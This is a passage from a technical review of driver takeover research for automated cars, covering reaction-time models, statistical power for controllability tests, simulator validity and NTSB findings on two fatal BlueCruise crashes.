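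At 80 km/h, a car covers more than 330 m in 15 s. Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that takeover times overestimate how ready people are, since the average of 2.7 s falls when drivers are looking at the road least. The display probably drew their eyes away even more. It showed a shrinking red bar while the driver had time left, and then two turquoise bars that met once the driver had held the buttons long enough. A car that used only sound, or let drivers take over simply by steering, might get their eyes back on the road sooner.

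The 15 s measures how long drivers on the public road took to return to their usual habits when nothing urgent was happening and they could glance back at the display or put their phone away. It should not be treated as the minimum safe budget. At AstaZero, drivers with a 9 s budget stopped looking away from the road after 5.7 s on average, and all of them avoided the balloon car. People can probably drive adequately somewhat before 15 s, but someone who is still glancing at the dashboard could easily miss a hazard that the car has not warned them about.

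### Objections to the takeover experiment

In *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) report that researchers had published at least 200 experiments in this style, and argue that most of this work bears little resemblance to real automated driving. All three admit to having joined in enthusiastically, and de Winter co-wrote the 2019 analysis of 129 studies.

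The critics accept that drivers will sometimes have to take over on real roads, but they object to the obstacle that appears with 5 to 7 s to go. They suspect that researchers like it because it produces convenient data. With less time, some participants crash and leave gaps in the results. With much more time, takeover times become long and varied, making conditions harder to compare. Almost all the studies (96%) took place in simulators, and the critics doubt that an ethics board would allow Gold's version in a real car without precautions such as balloon obstacles.

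At 120 km/h, a car travels 233 m in 7 s, so to request a takeover 7 s before reaching an obstacle, it would have to detect the obstacle from at least that far away. De Winter and colleagues doubt that sensors can do this reliably. In reply to colleagues who pointed out that some experiments used lower speeds, they said that most involve motorways and that many used 130 km/h. This reply is only partly convincing, because seven of the ten time-budget experiments for which Liang and colleagues give a speed used less than 120 km/h.

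Carmakers have also sold slower systems than the critics had in mind. At their top speeds, the BMW and Mercedes systems described earlier travel only 117 m and 185 m, respectively, in 7 s. The objection therefore applies less to these cars than to the typical experiment. It will matter more if Mercedes reaches its planned 130 km/h, at which a car travels 253 m in 7 s. For roadworks and motorway exits, the car may not need to detect anything, because a map can supply the location. But the car could then give at least 20 s of warning, so there would be no reason to test 7 s.

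De Winter and colleagues see no reason why a car that can detect an obstacle 233 m away should hand control to a human instead of responding itself. The arithmetic supports them, since a car can stop from 120 km/h within that distance by braking at only 2.4 m/s², about a third of the rate assumed for an emergency stop. The participants in Gold's experiment, who had to look up from a tablet first, averaged more than twice that acceleration with the 7 s budget.

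One counterargument is that better technology will let cars issue requests more often. De Winter and colleagues answer that drivers can rely on requests only if the car never fails to issue one when needed, and that a car this good might as well do all the driving. That conclusion goes too far, because recognising a problem can be much easier than solving it. A car may detect that roadworks have closed its lane but be unable to follow a worker's hand signals. It could stop, but a stationary car on a motorway is also a hazard, and a person would still have to get it moving.

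Even so, such a car should slow down while it waits for the driver. The draft UN rules in Pipkorn's thesis also assume that a car can give more than ten seconds' notice of a hazard. An experiment in which the car gives five seconds' warning and doesn't brake is therefore best understood as a test of what happens when conditional automation falls short of its specification. De Winter and colleagues would accept such a test if the researchers described it as a "what if" scenario.

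In the 2019 analysis, 93% of the takeover times followed a request from the car. On real roads, however, people usually act first. De Winter and colleagues cite a study of self-driving test cars in which humans initiated three-quarters of the 159,840 disengagements of the automation. They also point to crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in which the car failed to detect the hazard and so gave no request. They conclude that takeovers without a request need more research.

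This conclusion applies to supervised automation, the kind most buyers can now get, but the figures are weaker evidence about conditional automation. A safety driver in a test car watches the road and has good reason to step in early, so many of those interventions may have been unnecessary. A driver who is allowed to read can't monitor the road in the same way, and will probably notice a hazard the car has missed too late or not at all. This makes missed requests more dangerous in conditional automation, even if they are rarer. None of the takeover experiments described here tested that case, because the car always gave a request.

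De Winter and colleagues also argue that much of what the experiments found was already known. Braking studies from before the Second World War had found that people react more slowly when they are distracted or the task is complex, with average reaction times from 0.25 s in a stationary car to 1.65 s in demanding conditions. Some of their colleagues objected that results from manual driving don't carry over to automated cars. De Winter and colleagues replied that if results depend so much on context, researchers should use real automated cars instead of simulators.

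That criticism is fair for experiments that add another distracting task to Gold's design. But old braking studies couldn't have shown that a request makes people look away from the road, or that a few seconds between the request and the hazard can prevent the rough manoeuvres that Gold found. Both findings came from studies in real cars, as the critics recommend, although a hidden person was driving instead of an automated system.

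**How long people drive.** Participants in the experiments drove for an average of 51 minutes including practice, and half the studies lasted 36 minutes or less. Many studies also included several takeovers, so drivers had little chance to become drowsy. De Winter and colleagues think the usual takeover times may therefore be too optimistic. Other researchers replied that this calls for more takeover research, and pointed out that several experiments had already had people drive for an hour and a half to three hours. Those drivers got tired but still took over quickly.

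This evidence counts against the critics' own worry, at least for drives of up to three hours. Their explanation is that people respond faster with each request as they learn what to expect, which could hide the effect of fatigue. If so, longer sessions won't solve the problem. Measuring the effect of fatigue would require giving a tired driver a single request that they had no reason to expect, and each participant could provide that measurement only once.

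## Surprise, repetition and the number of drivers

The same limit applies to any test that depends on surprise, because a driver who has met one staged hazard starts watching for the next. To record a hundred surprised reactions, a researcher needs a hundred drivers, and few tests of automated cars have had that many.

### What makes an event surprising

An event is surprising if it differs from what the person expected. The formal measure, which Engström and colleagues give in their account of predictive processing, is the negative logarithm of the event's probability. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

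surprise = −log₂ p

Suppose a driver at AstaZero expects a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting an obstacle. The surprise of meeting the rubbish bag is then about 10 bits. If the researchers repeat the drive, the driver might expect a 1 in 2 chance, and the surprise of a second bag is only 1 bit. These invented probabilities show how surprise differs from urgency, which depends on how little time is left. The second bag is just as urgent as the first because it still appears about three seconds ahead.

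An event is novel if the person has never met it before, whether or not they expected it. The Leeds drivers who had read that their automation would fail found the first failure novel but not very surprising. A familiar object such as a rubbish bag is still surprising in the middle of a lane.

Ruscio, Ciceri and Biassoni (2015) tried to separate some of these effects, which a single reaction time would combine, by using a warning device they built in real driving. Surprising events slowed the decision to brake, and misleading warnings slowed the earlier visual search for the hazard. Warnings that matched the event sped up the decision.

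An automated car can surprise people without putting them in danger. For *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) drove 20 people twice round a 17 km motorway route near Eindhoven. Each participant sat in the back of a Renault Espace behind a partition that hid the driver, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road. They watched funny animal videos while the car changed lanes, overtook and slowed suddenly near a speed camera, following a script they had not seen. In interviews afterwards, participants said some of what the car did had surprised them, although nothing had gone wrong. On one of the two drives, a wristband vibrated before some of the manoeuvres, which may have made people notice more. Participants couldn't intervene, so the study can't show how surprise affects braking.

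Dong and colleagues also cite Carsten and Martens's distinction between a car that does something unexpected and one that fails to do something expected. The bag at AstaZero could produce the second kind of surprise as well as the ordinary surprise of an obstacle. Unlike unexpected braking, a failure to brake doesn't happen at a definite moment, so a driver who is waiting for the car to brake can only gradually conclude that it has left braking too late.

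### Expectation and braking time

The best-known estimates of how expectation affects braking come from Marc Green's 2000 review. As Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) summarise it in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, drivers take 0.70 to 0.75 s to brake for an event they fully anticipate, 1.25 s for an unexpected but common one, such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 s for a surprise, such as something suddenly entering their path. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 10 m further before the driver brakes for a surprise than for a fully anticipated event.

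That same year, Heikki Summala objected that these figures don't account for urgency. He pointed to evidence that drivers respond to highly unexpected events within a second if the situation is urgent enough. The two positions are compatible if reaction time depends on both expectation and urgency, but then no single number can describe how quickly drivers react to a surprise.

Researchers also disagree about when to start measuring reaction time. Green's website, Visual Expert, distinguishes the moment when the driver could first have seen the obstacle from the moment when the driver actually perceived it. A much-cited 1986 experiment by Olson and Sivak started from the second. The researchers had drivers return to the scene and point out where they had first seen the "unexpected" obstacle. By then the drivers knew what to look for, so they might have spotted it from farther away than they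 had the first time.

Markkula and colleagues collected recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes from cars, lorries and buses in ordinary use, rather than staging events. They measured looming, which is how fast the image of the vehicle ahead was growing. Drivers typically began braking less than a second after the urgency reached a certain threshold, and sooner when the urgency was higher. The researchers concluded that drivers react quickly to looming, which builds up later, rather than slowly to a "hazard onset" chosen by the experimenter, such as brake lights coming on.

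These emergencies were real, but they were not a random sample. To count as a near-crash, an event had to involve a manoeuvre close to the limits of the vehicle, with braking above 0.5 g as a guideline. This criterion would have excluded most drivers who noticed the problem early and slowed gently, so the data describe drivers who ended up in trouble better than they describe drivers in general.

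### Timing a response from the first surprise

Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, proposed a way to time responses that works outside the laboratory. As *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains, they start the clock at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. Suppose a car that should give way approaches on a side road. The driver on the main road may see it for ten seconds with no reason to brake. The clock starts only when the other car is going too fast to stop comfortably.

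From then on, the driver gathers evidence until there is enough to act. The Waymo team marks a second moment, when the conflict has become obvious, and calls the interval between the two the ramp-up time. For a braking car ahead, the first moment is usually when its brake lights come on unexpectedly, and the second is when its image is growing at 0.05 radians per second. The team fitted a straight line to 36 crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was alert and looking at the road:

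response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The driver responds after 0.63 s if the evidence arrives all at once, and after about 2.0 s if it takes three seconds to build up. Green's figure of 1.25 s for brake lights is right only when the evidence takes about 1.3 s to build up.

Waymo uses the formula to set a standard for its cars. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares them with a simulated driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict. Changing the constant in the formula makes this driver quicker or slower, much like choosing a different percentile of the human population.

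If the formula is right, a reaction time from a staged event is hard to apply elsewhere. By choosing how hard the car in front brakes and how close it is, the experimenter also sets the ramp-up time, and therefore much of the reaction time. In four simulator studies, average response times to a surprise braking event ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 s. The formula accounted for 62% of that variation, although it was not based on data from any of the four. But four averages are too few for a strong test, and the formula predicted 2.36 s for the slowest study, 0.8 s less than the observed average.

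The method also requires someone to decide what counts as the first surprise. The AstaZero bag shows how much this choice can change the result. If the bag was 0.6 m wide, its image reached the 0.05 threshold about 0.8 s before the car would have hit it. The formula predicts a response 1.6 s before impact if the clock starts when the lead car began to swerve, and 1.1 s before impact if it starts a second later, when the object was in full view. The median drivers in the third Volvo experiment began to steer 1.3 to 1.6 s before impact, which is on time or late by the first calculation and early by the second. The formula describes people driving by hand behind other vehicles, so neither result should be used to judge those drivers. For someone who expects the car to brake, the relevant surprise may be that it hasn't, and the time of that surprise is even harder to determine.

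Even a well-chosen starting point for measuring reaction time can mislead if drivers have a good reason to wait. According to *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), drivers who meet an oncoming car in their lane follow a pattern of stimulus, wait and response. Waiting can make sense because the other car may move back, and swerving too soon could cause the collision. Counting the wait as reaction time makes their reactions seem slower than they are.

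*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer model meant to predict which manoeuvre a driver chooses as well as when. In the simulation, surprise accumulates while the driver's current plan looks increasingly unsuitable, and the driver makes a new plan once the surprise reaches a threshold. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit human behaviour in two scenarios, one with a braking car ahead and one with an oncoming car cutting across, then tested it unchanged on a car pulling out at a junction. However, a likely collision counts as surprising in this model partly because the driver wants to avoid it. Combining expectation and danger in one quantity may help to predict behaviour, but it makes the model less useful for finding out which of the two made a driver brake.

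### What repetition changes

Researchers often show each driver the same emergency several times because it costs less and lets them compare each driver's responses across repetitions. In *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking* (2013), Ljung Aust, Engström and Viström tested how repetition affects the results. Drivers in a moving-base simulator followed a car that braked hard, some with a collision warning and some without. The warning made no difference the first time the car braked hard, but had a strong effect when the event was repeated.

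The researchers' explanation is that drivers learned what the warning predicted. On the first occasion, drivers responded to the situation itself, and their response times depended strongly on the gap to the car ahead. After that, those with a warning braked at the sound, and the size of the gap no longer determined their response times. Averaging over all the trials would have shown a benefit from the warning that did not appear among unprepared drivers. A modest initial benefit could have been missed, however, because each driver provides only one first exposure but several repeats, which makes an initial benefit harder to detect than a later one.

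The same thing could easily happen with takeover requests. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) gave 57 people nine takeovers each in a simulator, 513 in all. Every request came 7 s before the car would reach a crash site in its lane, and the driver had to pull out to the left to pass it. To limit learning, the researchers gave participants a ten-minute practice drive, varied the order of the nine conditions between drivers, and made each request at a random moment 30 to 60 s after the automation took over.

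Varying the order stops practice from favouring one condition over another, but drivers can still learn that the tone means a crash ahead and a move to the left. Even with the random timing, they can be almost sure that a request will arrive within the minute. The study is therefore good evidence that heavier traffic makes takeovers riskier, as it found on every measure. It is weaker evidence for its conclusion that drivers need a buffer of about 5 to 6 s after taking over, because someone who had not taken over for a month might need longer.

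Repeating an event doesn't invalidate every comparison. In a 2010 experiment, Engström, Ljung Aust and Viström found that drivers released the accelerator much sooner when braking events were repeated, and that a memory task delayed the release by 178 ms. The delay did not depend significantly on how often drivers had met the event, so the researchers argued that it should also apply to real surprises. Repetition distorts a comparison when practice changes the difference between the conditions as well as the overall speed of response. Practice changed that difference for the warning, which drivers could learn to use, but apparently not for the memory task.

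Benderius, Markkula and colleagues (2013), in *Driver behaviour in unexpected critical events and in repeated exposures*, surprised lorry drivers in a simulator once and then repeated the event with slight changes. Most features of the drivers' steering stayed the same, whereas braking generally changes with repetition. The only significant difference was in how long before the collision they began to steer, which is the main result for anyone studying whether drivers act in time, though a minor exception for someone designing a steering system.

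### The cost of one surprise per driver

The figures in this part are calculations from published counts, not results that the researchers reported. At AstaZero, 21 of 76 drivers crashed, or 28%. If those drivers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 19% to 39%, which is narrow enough to say that crashes were common. But the interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for the fact that all the drivers worked for a carmaker or that the 76 drives combined several versions of the test.

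Comparing two groups is much harder. Suppose a new safety measure would halve the crash rate, from 28% to 14%. The number of drivers needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two crash rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 129 drivers per group, or 258 in total, each of whom can take part only once.

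The main comparison of drivers with and without a hands-on-wheel rule had 30 drivers per group. If the rule halved the crash rate from 28% to 14%, a comparison of that size would have only about a 27% chance of a significant result. For that chance to reach 80%, the rule would have had to cut the crash rate to about 3%.

Nine drivers crashed with the rule and seven without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 16 percentage points fewer crashes with the rule to 29 points more. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that holding the wheel prevents nearly all such crashes, but the benefit could still be large enough to matter for road safety.

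Researchers can get more information from each driver by measuring how late they responded instead of only whether they crashed. The number of drivers needed per group is then 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 drivers per group, or 126 altogether. But an earlier response matters only if it prevents crashes or makes them less severe, and the experiment may be too small to show that it does.

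Repetition reduces the number of drivers needed by far more. If each driver experiences both conditions, and their two response times have a correlation of 0.5, 32 drivers are enough to detect the same difference. A researcher who gives up surprise therefore needs only a quarter as many drivers, which is probably much of the reason repeated trials are popular.

### Twenty out of twenty

Carmakers need to know whether ordinary drivers can avoid harm when an assistance system fails or reaches its limits. Engineers call this controllability. A common rule is to test 20 drivers and pass the system only if all 20 cope.

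The rule comes from a European industry project called RESPONSE. Its third stage produced a code of practice in October 2006, which ACEA, the carmakers' association, published as the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009). ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems. The code allows three kinds of final proof: a test with naive drivers, the judgement of an expert panel, or a direct recommendation from the development team. L3Pilot's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022) extends the work to automated driving.

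*How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021), by researchers at BMW, derives the rule and connects it with ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, which distinguishes controllability levels such as 85%, 95% and 99%. (The BMW researchers call the standard the foundation of the approach, but its first edition appeared in 2011, five years after the code.) Suppose that only 85% of drivers can control the failure. The chance that 20 drivers picked at random all succeed is:

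0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039

This is below the usual 5% threshold, so a tester who sees 20 successes can reject a true success rate of 85% or lower. Nineteen successes out of 19 would also be enough, since 0.85¹⁹ is about 0.046. The BMW researchers suggest that the extra driver comes from a two-sided test, but that would need 23 drivers. Twenty may have been chosen because it is a round number.

The table gives the smallest sample that supports each level of controllability at the 5% threshold. The numbers in the first row come from the BMW paper, and the rest are calculated by the same method.

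| Share of drivers who can cope | Nobody fails | One fails | Two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 85% | 19 | 30 | 40 |
| More than 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| More than 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| More than 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A system can pass with 20 out of 20 even if nearly one driver in seven would crash. That crash rate may be acceptable for a failure that almost never happens or does little harm, and the code also has categories for exposure and severity. It would be alarming if the hazard were a rubbish bag that the car is designed not to detect. A system tested with the AstaZero hazard, at least, would almost certainly have failed, because with a crash rate of 28%, the chance of 20 successes in a row is about 1 in 650.

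Fairly good systems also often fail under this rule. If 5% of drivers would crash, the system fails the test 64% of the time. A company might then be tempted to change something trivial and try again. With three attempts, a system with 85% controllability has an 11% chance of passing at least once, compared with 4% for a single attempt. The BMW researchers warn against a similar trick, adding ten more drivers after seeing a failure.

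A pass covers only the hazard that the company staged, and a car that failed could pass without being improved if drivers saw the obstacle earlier. The rule also doesn't require a comparison with manual driving. Wiggerich's test included one, and all 19 manual drivers avoided the target, which was just enough drivers for a pass.

The BMW researchers consider tests with drivers impractical for levels above 90% and recommend expert assessment instead. However, in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, Galaske, Farid and Bengler compared experts with naive participants in a simulator and found no advantage for the experts they studied. Expert assessment, the approved alternative to a large sample, may therefore be little better than a small sample at the levels where safety matters most.

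### Saving the surprise

Experimenters have several ways to keep drivers from anticipating a hazard. One is to add filler events, though these work less well if they make people drive defensively, as the Iowa distractors did. In a track test for the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, 64 drivers followed another car while doing a series of four tasks that briefly took their eyes off the road, before a crash threat appeared. The tasks gave drivers something to do and a plausible reason for being there, without suggesting that a crash was coming.

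If some warnings or takeover requests in a test are false alarms, drivers can't safely swerve left as soon as they hear the sound, and have to look at the road first. But they may also start to ignore the signal, or search for the hazard more slowly, as Ruscio's drivers did after misleading warnings. A test with many false alarms measures how people respond to an unreliable system. That is reasonable if the real system is about as unreliable, but a company testing a prototype may not know how often it will be wrong.

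A single critical event at the end of a long, dull drive, as at AstaZero, preserves the most surprise but costs the most per result. It can also fail if earlier participants tell later ones about the bag, which is a particular risk when they all work for the same company.

A study can also measure the effect of repetition instead of trying to prevent it. *Repeated Measures Testing of Driver Collision Warning* (2015) divided 32 drivers into four groups of eight, who met a collision threat on each of two drives. One group had a warning both times, one had none, and the other two had it only on the first or only on the second drive. The first drive compares 16 drivers who had a warning with 16 who did not, all of them surprised, and the second shows how much expectation changes the result. Sixteen drivers per condition are too few to detect anything but a large effect on surprised drivers, so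 the design is more reliable for showing that repetition matters than for measuring how a warning affects drivers who don't expect the threat.

When the outcome has to be a crash rate, nothing really substitutes for more drivers. If five laboratories each ran the same two groups of 30, they would have 150 drivers per group, enough to detect a fall in the crash rate from 28% to 14%. They would have to agree on the car's speed, the obstacle and the moment it comes into view, and then leave the script unchanged.

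## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour on the road

Testing more drivers makes a crash rate more precise, but even a test of 300 drivers on a proving ground shows only how people behave there. Applying the result to ordinary roads requires a separate argument, and how strong that argument must be depends on how the result will be used. An engineer choosing between two warnings can rely on a weaker argument than a regulator estimating how many people will crash.

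### Kinds of validity

A test has *absolute validity* if it gives the same values as measurements on the road, and *relative validity* if only the direction of the difference between conditions is the same. Some researchers define relative validity more strictly, requiring the test values to match the road values after multiplication by a fixed factor.

Suppose a carmaker compares two takeover signals at 120 km/h with a time budget of 5 s, so that a driver who only brakes must react within 2.6 s. Drivers take an average of 2.4 s to react to signal A and 2.0 s to signal B in the simulator, and 3.0 s and 2.5 s on the road. The simulator has relative validity even in the strict sense, because each road time is 1.25 times the simulator time, and the carmaker would be right to choose B. But the simulator lacks absolute validity. A carmaker who assumed that drivers react as fast on the road as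 in the simulator would also approve A, even though the average driver on the road would brake too late with it.

Physical fidelity is how closely the equipment reproduces the look, sound and forces of driving. Behavioural validity is whether people make the same decisions as they would on the road. Hock and colleagues expect realistic equipment to help, but point out that the two don't always go together. A simulator can reproduce the forces of hard braking very well, but the driver can still remember that nobody can get hurt. They also mention the common criticism that simulated hazards show what people can do rather than what they choose to do. This is a serious problem for research on automation, because the drivers who watched the bag approach at AstaZero were physically able to steer round it.

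Researchers also measure *presence*, the feeling of being in the simulated place instead of in a room with screens. The researchers hope that drivers who feel present will behave as they would on a real road.

### The same ball on a track and in a simulator

A French experiment on manual driving tested both ideas by giving people the same surprise in a car and in a simulator. Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021), in *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, had 28 people drive a Citroën C3 round a 1.5 km test circuit for about 20 minutes, at speeds given by a recorded voice. Twice, while they were driving at 60 km/h, a gym ball a metre across rolled into the road just ahead of them. A few weeks later, the same people drove a copy of the circuit in a moving-base simulator and met the ball twice more. The researchers presented the sessions as two unrelated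 studies to preserve the surprise. They had another 13 people drive only in the simulator, to test whether meeting the ball beforehand made a difference.

When there was no ball, speed, heart rate, breathing and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the simulator and the car, which the researchers count as absolute validity. The only noticeable difference was that drivers moved the steering wheel more in the simulator.

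The real car and the simulator differed more clearly when the ball appeared. In the real car, drivers' heart rates rose by about five beats a minute, and their breathing and skin conductance also showed signs of stress. The researchers found no such reaction in the simulator, although heart rates there were about four beats a minute higher at the first ball than at the second, so the first may have startled people a little. The ball also changed how much people steered in the real car, but not clearly in the simulator. So a simulator can pass a validity check on ordinary driving and still fail to reproduce drivers' reactions to a hazard, which are what matter for these tests.

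The paper is inconsistent about braking. According to the abstract, drivers braked 20% more often in the simulator, but the detailed results show no significant difference in deceleration between the two settings. The discussion agrees with the abstract in some places and with the detailed results in others. The researchers also averaged their measurements over 30 seconds around the ball event, which makes them a poor measure of how quickly drivers reacted.

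The presence questionnaire did not predict any of this. The 28 people who drove in both settings scored the simulator higher than the real car on three of the scales, by about half a point out of five. (The abstract states the reverse.) Gemonet and colleagues suggest that people may be more critical of a strange, empty test circuit than of an environment they know to be artificial. Because the simulator also caused less stress than the real car, a high presence score is poor evidence that drivers will treat a hazard as real.

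The difference in steering could affect tests of automated cars. Drivers in the AstaZero test mostly steered to avoid the object. If simulators discourage swerving, a simulated version of that test might produce a different crash rate even if drivers understood the situation equally well. But nobody in the French experiment used automation, so it can't show whether a simulator changes how long people wait for the car to act.

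### Takeovers in a simulator and on the road

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared how long one group of drivers took to take over from automation in a simulator with how long another group took on the road, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot. Before taking over, both groups had only been watching the automation. The distributions of takeover times in the two settings correlated strongly, which the researchers treated as support for the simulator's validity.

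The correlation can't show that someone who is slow in a simulator is also slow on the road, because different people drove in each setting. It compares only the shapes of the two distributions, which would correlate perfectly even if every road time were half the simulator time. Drivers did take over faster on the road, according to a summary in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026). The comparison therefore supports relative validity at most, and it covers only drivers who were already watching.

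Other researchers expect the opposite error. Azimi and colleagues warn that real drivers may engage later and vary more than their participants did. One reason, according to *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), is that people outside the laboratory will go much longer without having to intervene, whereas some of the study's participants could roughly predict when the next takeover would come.

These views are compatible. Moving an experiment from a simulator to a road makes the surroundings real, but the driver is still a participant who expects to take over sometime in the next hour. A road experiment can therefore produce faster reactions than a simulator, and drivers in both can react faster than an owner who hasn't had to take over for a month.

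### How participants differ from owners

Participants risk less than drivers on the road. Hock and colleagues note that some may care more about a high score in Tetris than about a simulated crash. They recommend docking participants' pay for crashes, including those the automation causes. This gives people a reason to drive carefully, but losing a few euros is much less serious than being injured, and participants trying to protect their pay might override the car more often than they would on the road.

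Drivers will probably avoid picking up a phone or closing their eyes when an experimenter is in the car, so they may seem more attentive than usual. If the experimenter can also brake or steer, as in the Virginia test, drivers may intervene less. The crash rate at AstaZero isn't enough to tell which effect was stronger there.

Most participants have never used the system before, so researchers see their first reactions to it. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a study in which new users of supervised automation drove with it extensively on real roads. Over time, they reported doing other things more often while driving and feeling less uncomfortable about not watching the system closely. A half-hour test probably underestimates this inattention. But owners learn where their car tends to fail, which first-time users can't know.

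The Volvo and BMW experiments used company employees, and many others use students. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), the 41 participants came from a local university, had an average age of 23 and had been driving for less than four years. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024) also relied mostly on young college students. Young people may react quickly, but they have less experience of what traffic is likely to do. Employees may trust their own company's car more than customers would. Hock and colleagues also point out that volunteers who came to try automated driving may be reluctant to switch it off.

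If someone drives for 300 hours a year and meets one critical cut-out, a test with one cut-out in half an hour presents them 600 times as often. Laboratory research suggests that how often hazards occur affects whether people notice them. When half of a set of short road videos contained a hazard, people could detect it after watching for less than half a second. In another experiment, where only 1% of the videos contained one, people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Drivers who have learned to expect few hazards may therefore miss some that participants in a test with frequent hazards would notice.

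### When owners switch the automation off

Interviews with owners avoid most of these problems. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, asked 103 users of Tesla's supervised automation systems, Autopilot and FSD Beta, why they switched them off. They often did so because they thought the car was about to fail. Users mentioned anticipated or actual failure 138 times, and objects and events such as debris, parked cars and roadworks 149 times. Some took over because a passenger was uncomfortable or because the car's behaviour towards other drivers embarrassed them.

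The counts are only a rough guide, because a program produced them by searching the transcripts for keywords that appeared close together. The largest count, 186, was for turns of various kinds, and may include some people talking about turning the system off. The sample was also unusual, because Nordhoff recruited people through social media and online Tesla forums, and 91% were men.

The interviews nevertheless suggest that much of the skill in supervising a car is taking over early, before an emergency. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) also describes many interventions that drivers began without a takeover request. These drivers had no request to be timed from, so the study measures the time between their first action and the automation switching off. A scripted hazard that appears three seconds ahead leaves drivers little chance to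 act early. It tests how they respond when they have failed to anticipate a hazard or could not have anticipated it. Such cases are probably a small share of real interventions but a large share of the dangerous ones.

Interviews can't show how often people fail to intervene, because drivers can only describe the problems they noticed. Someone who was looking at their phone when the car narrowly missed a parked van can't report the near miss.

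### Two fatal crashes

Crash investigations have the opposite gap, since they begin with the drivers who didn't intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two such cases in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free supervised automation, at night in early 2024. In San Antonio, the Ford hit a stationary Honda at 75 mph (120 km/h) and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, it hit a stationary car at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and pushed it into another, killing both drivers. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered before the impact.

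As with the bag at AstaZero, the car neither handled these hazards nor warned of them in time. Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, so that it would not brake for bridges and signs. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. Ford told investigators that it would not expect emergency braking, a separate system, to respond in such conditions either, given the technology of the time. The Volvo participants knew more about their car's limits than these drivers could have learned from the manual.

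The road was straight and lit, and the San Antonio driver could have seen the Honda from about 400 m away, or 12 seconds at his speed. By the stopping formula used earlier, with a reaction time of 1.5 s, he needed about 4 seconds. But he was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last 5 seconds, he glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, although another passage of the report puts the total at about one second.

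In the last half minute, the car had twice warned him to look at the road. Its timer allowed 5 seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset it, so a driver could look away about 96% of the time without a warning. At AstaZero, reminders came after 3.4 seconds, so drivers there may have been more attentive than owners whose cars monitor them less strictly.

The Philadelphia crash may be less like AstaZero than it first appears. The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking ahead for the last 5 seconds, but a camera image showed her holding what looked like a phone in front of her, and the NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. Another car had swerved round the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash. Investigators couldn't tell whether this was a cut-out, because the recording covered only the last two seconds. The San Antonio crash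 was not a cut-out, because the car that had avoided the Honda was at least 5 seconds ahead.

The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation, but investigators inferred this mainly from where the drivers looked and what they failed to do. They were unable to interview the Philadelphia driver and did not interview the San Antonio driver themselves. The conclusion is plausible, especially for the San Antonio driver, who had owned the car since it was new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. Drivers without any automation also hit stationary cars when they are drunk or looking at screens, so two crashes can't show how much BlueCruise added to the risk.

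These cases support the broader finding that drivers stop watching the road when a car does most of the driving. They are weaker evidence for expectation mismatch. The San Antonio driver told police that he thought a vehicle had stopped in the lane but that he hadn't seen it clearly. His account suggests distraction more than it suggests that he was waiting for the car to act.

National crash reports can't give a reliable rate either. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving supervised automation to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, and Ford reported 35. Much of that gap may come from how the companies learn about crashes. Tesla's cars often send the information automatically, whereas Ford found out about the San Antonio crash from an online forum two weeks later.

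The NTSB finished both investigations on 31 March 2026. It recommended that Ford's monitoring add up repeated short glances away from the road and recognise a phone held in the driver's line of sight. NHTSA was separately investigating BlueCruise in March, according to Carrier Management (2026).

### The driving assessors who kept watching

Eight Dutch driving assessors, who train the country's driving examiners, behaved very differently from the BlueCruise drivers. Bazilinskyy and colleagues took them through real traffic jams in a Wizard-of-Oz car that simulated conditional automation at up to 60 km/h. The assessors sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. The researchers told them they didn't have to watch the road while the automation was on, but with few exceptions they watched it anyway. They talked about checking their mirrors, tried to work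 out the reasons for takeover requests, and took control 43 times without a request, often because the car was holding up traffic.

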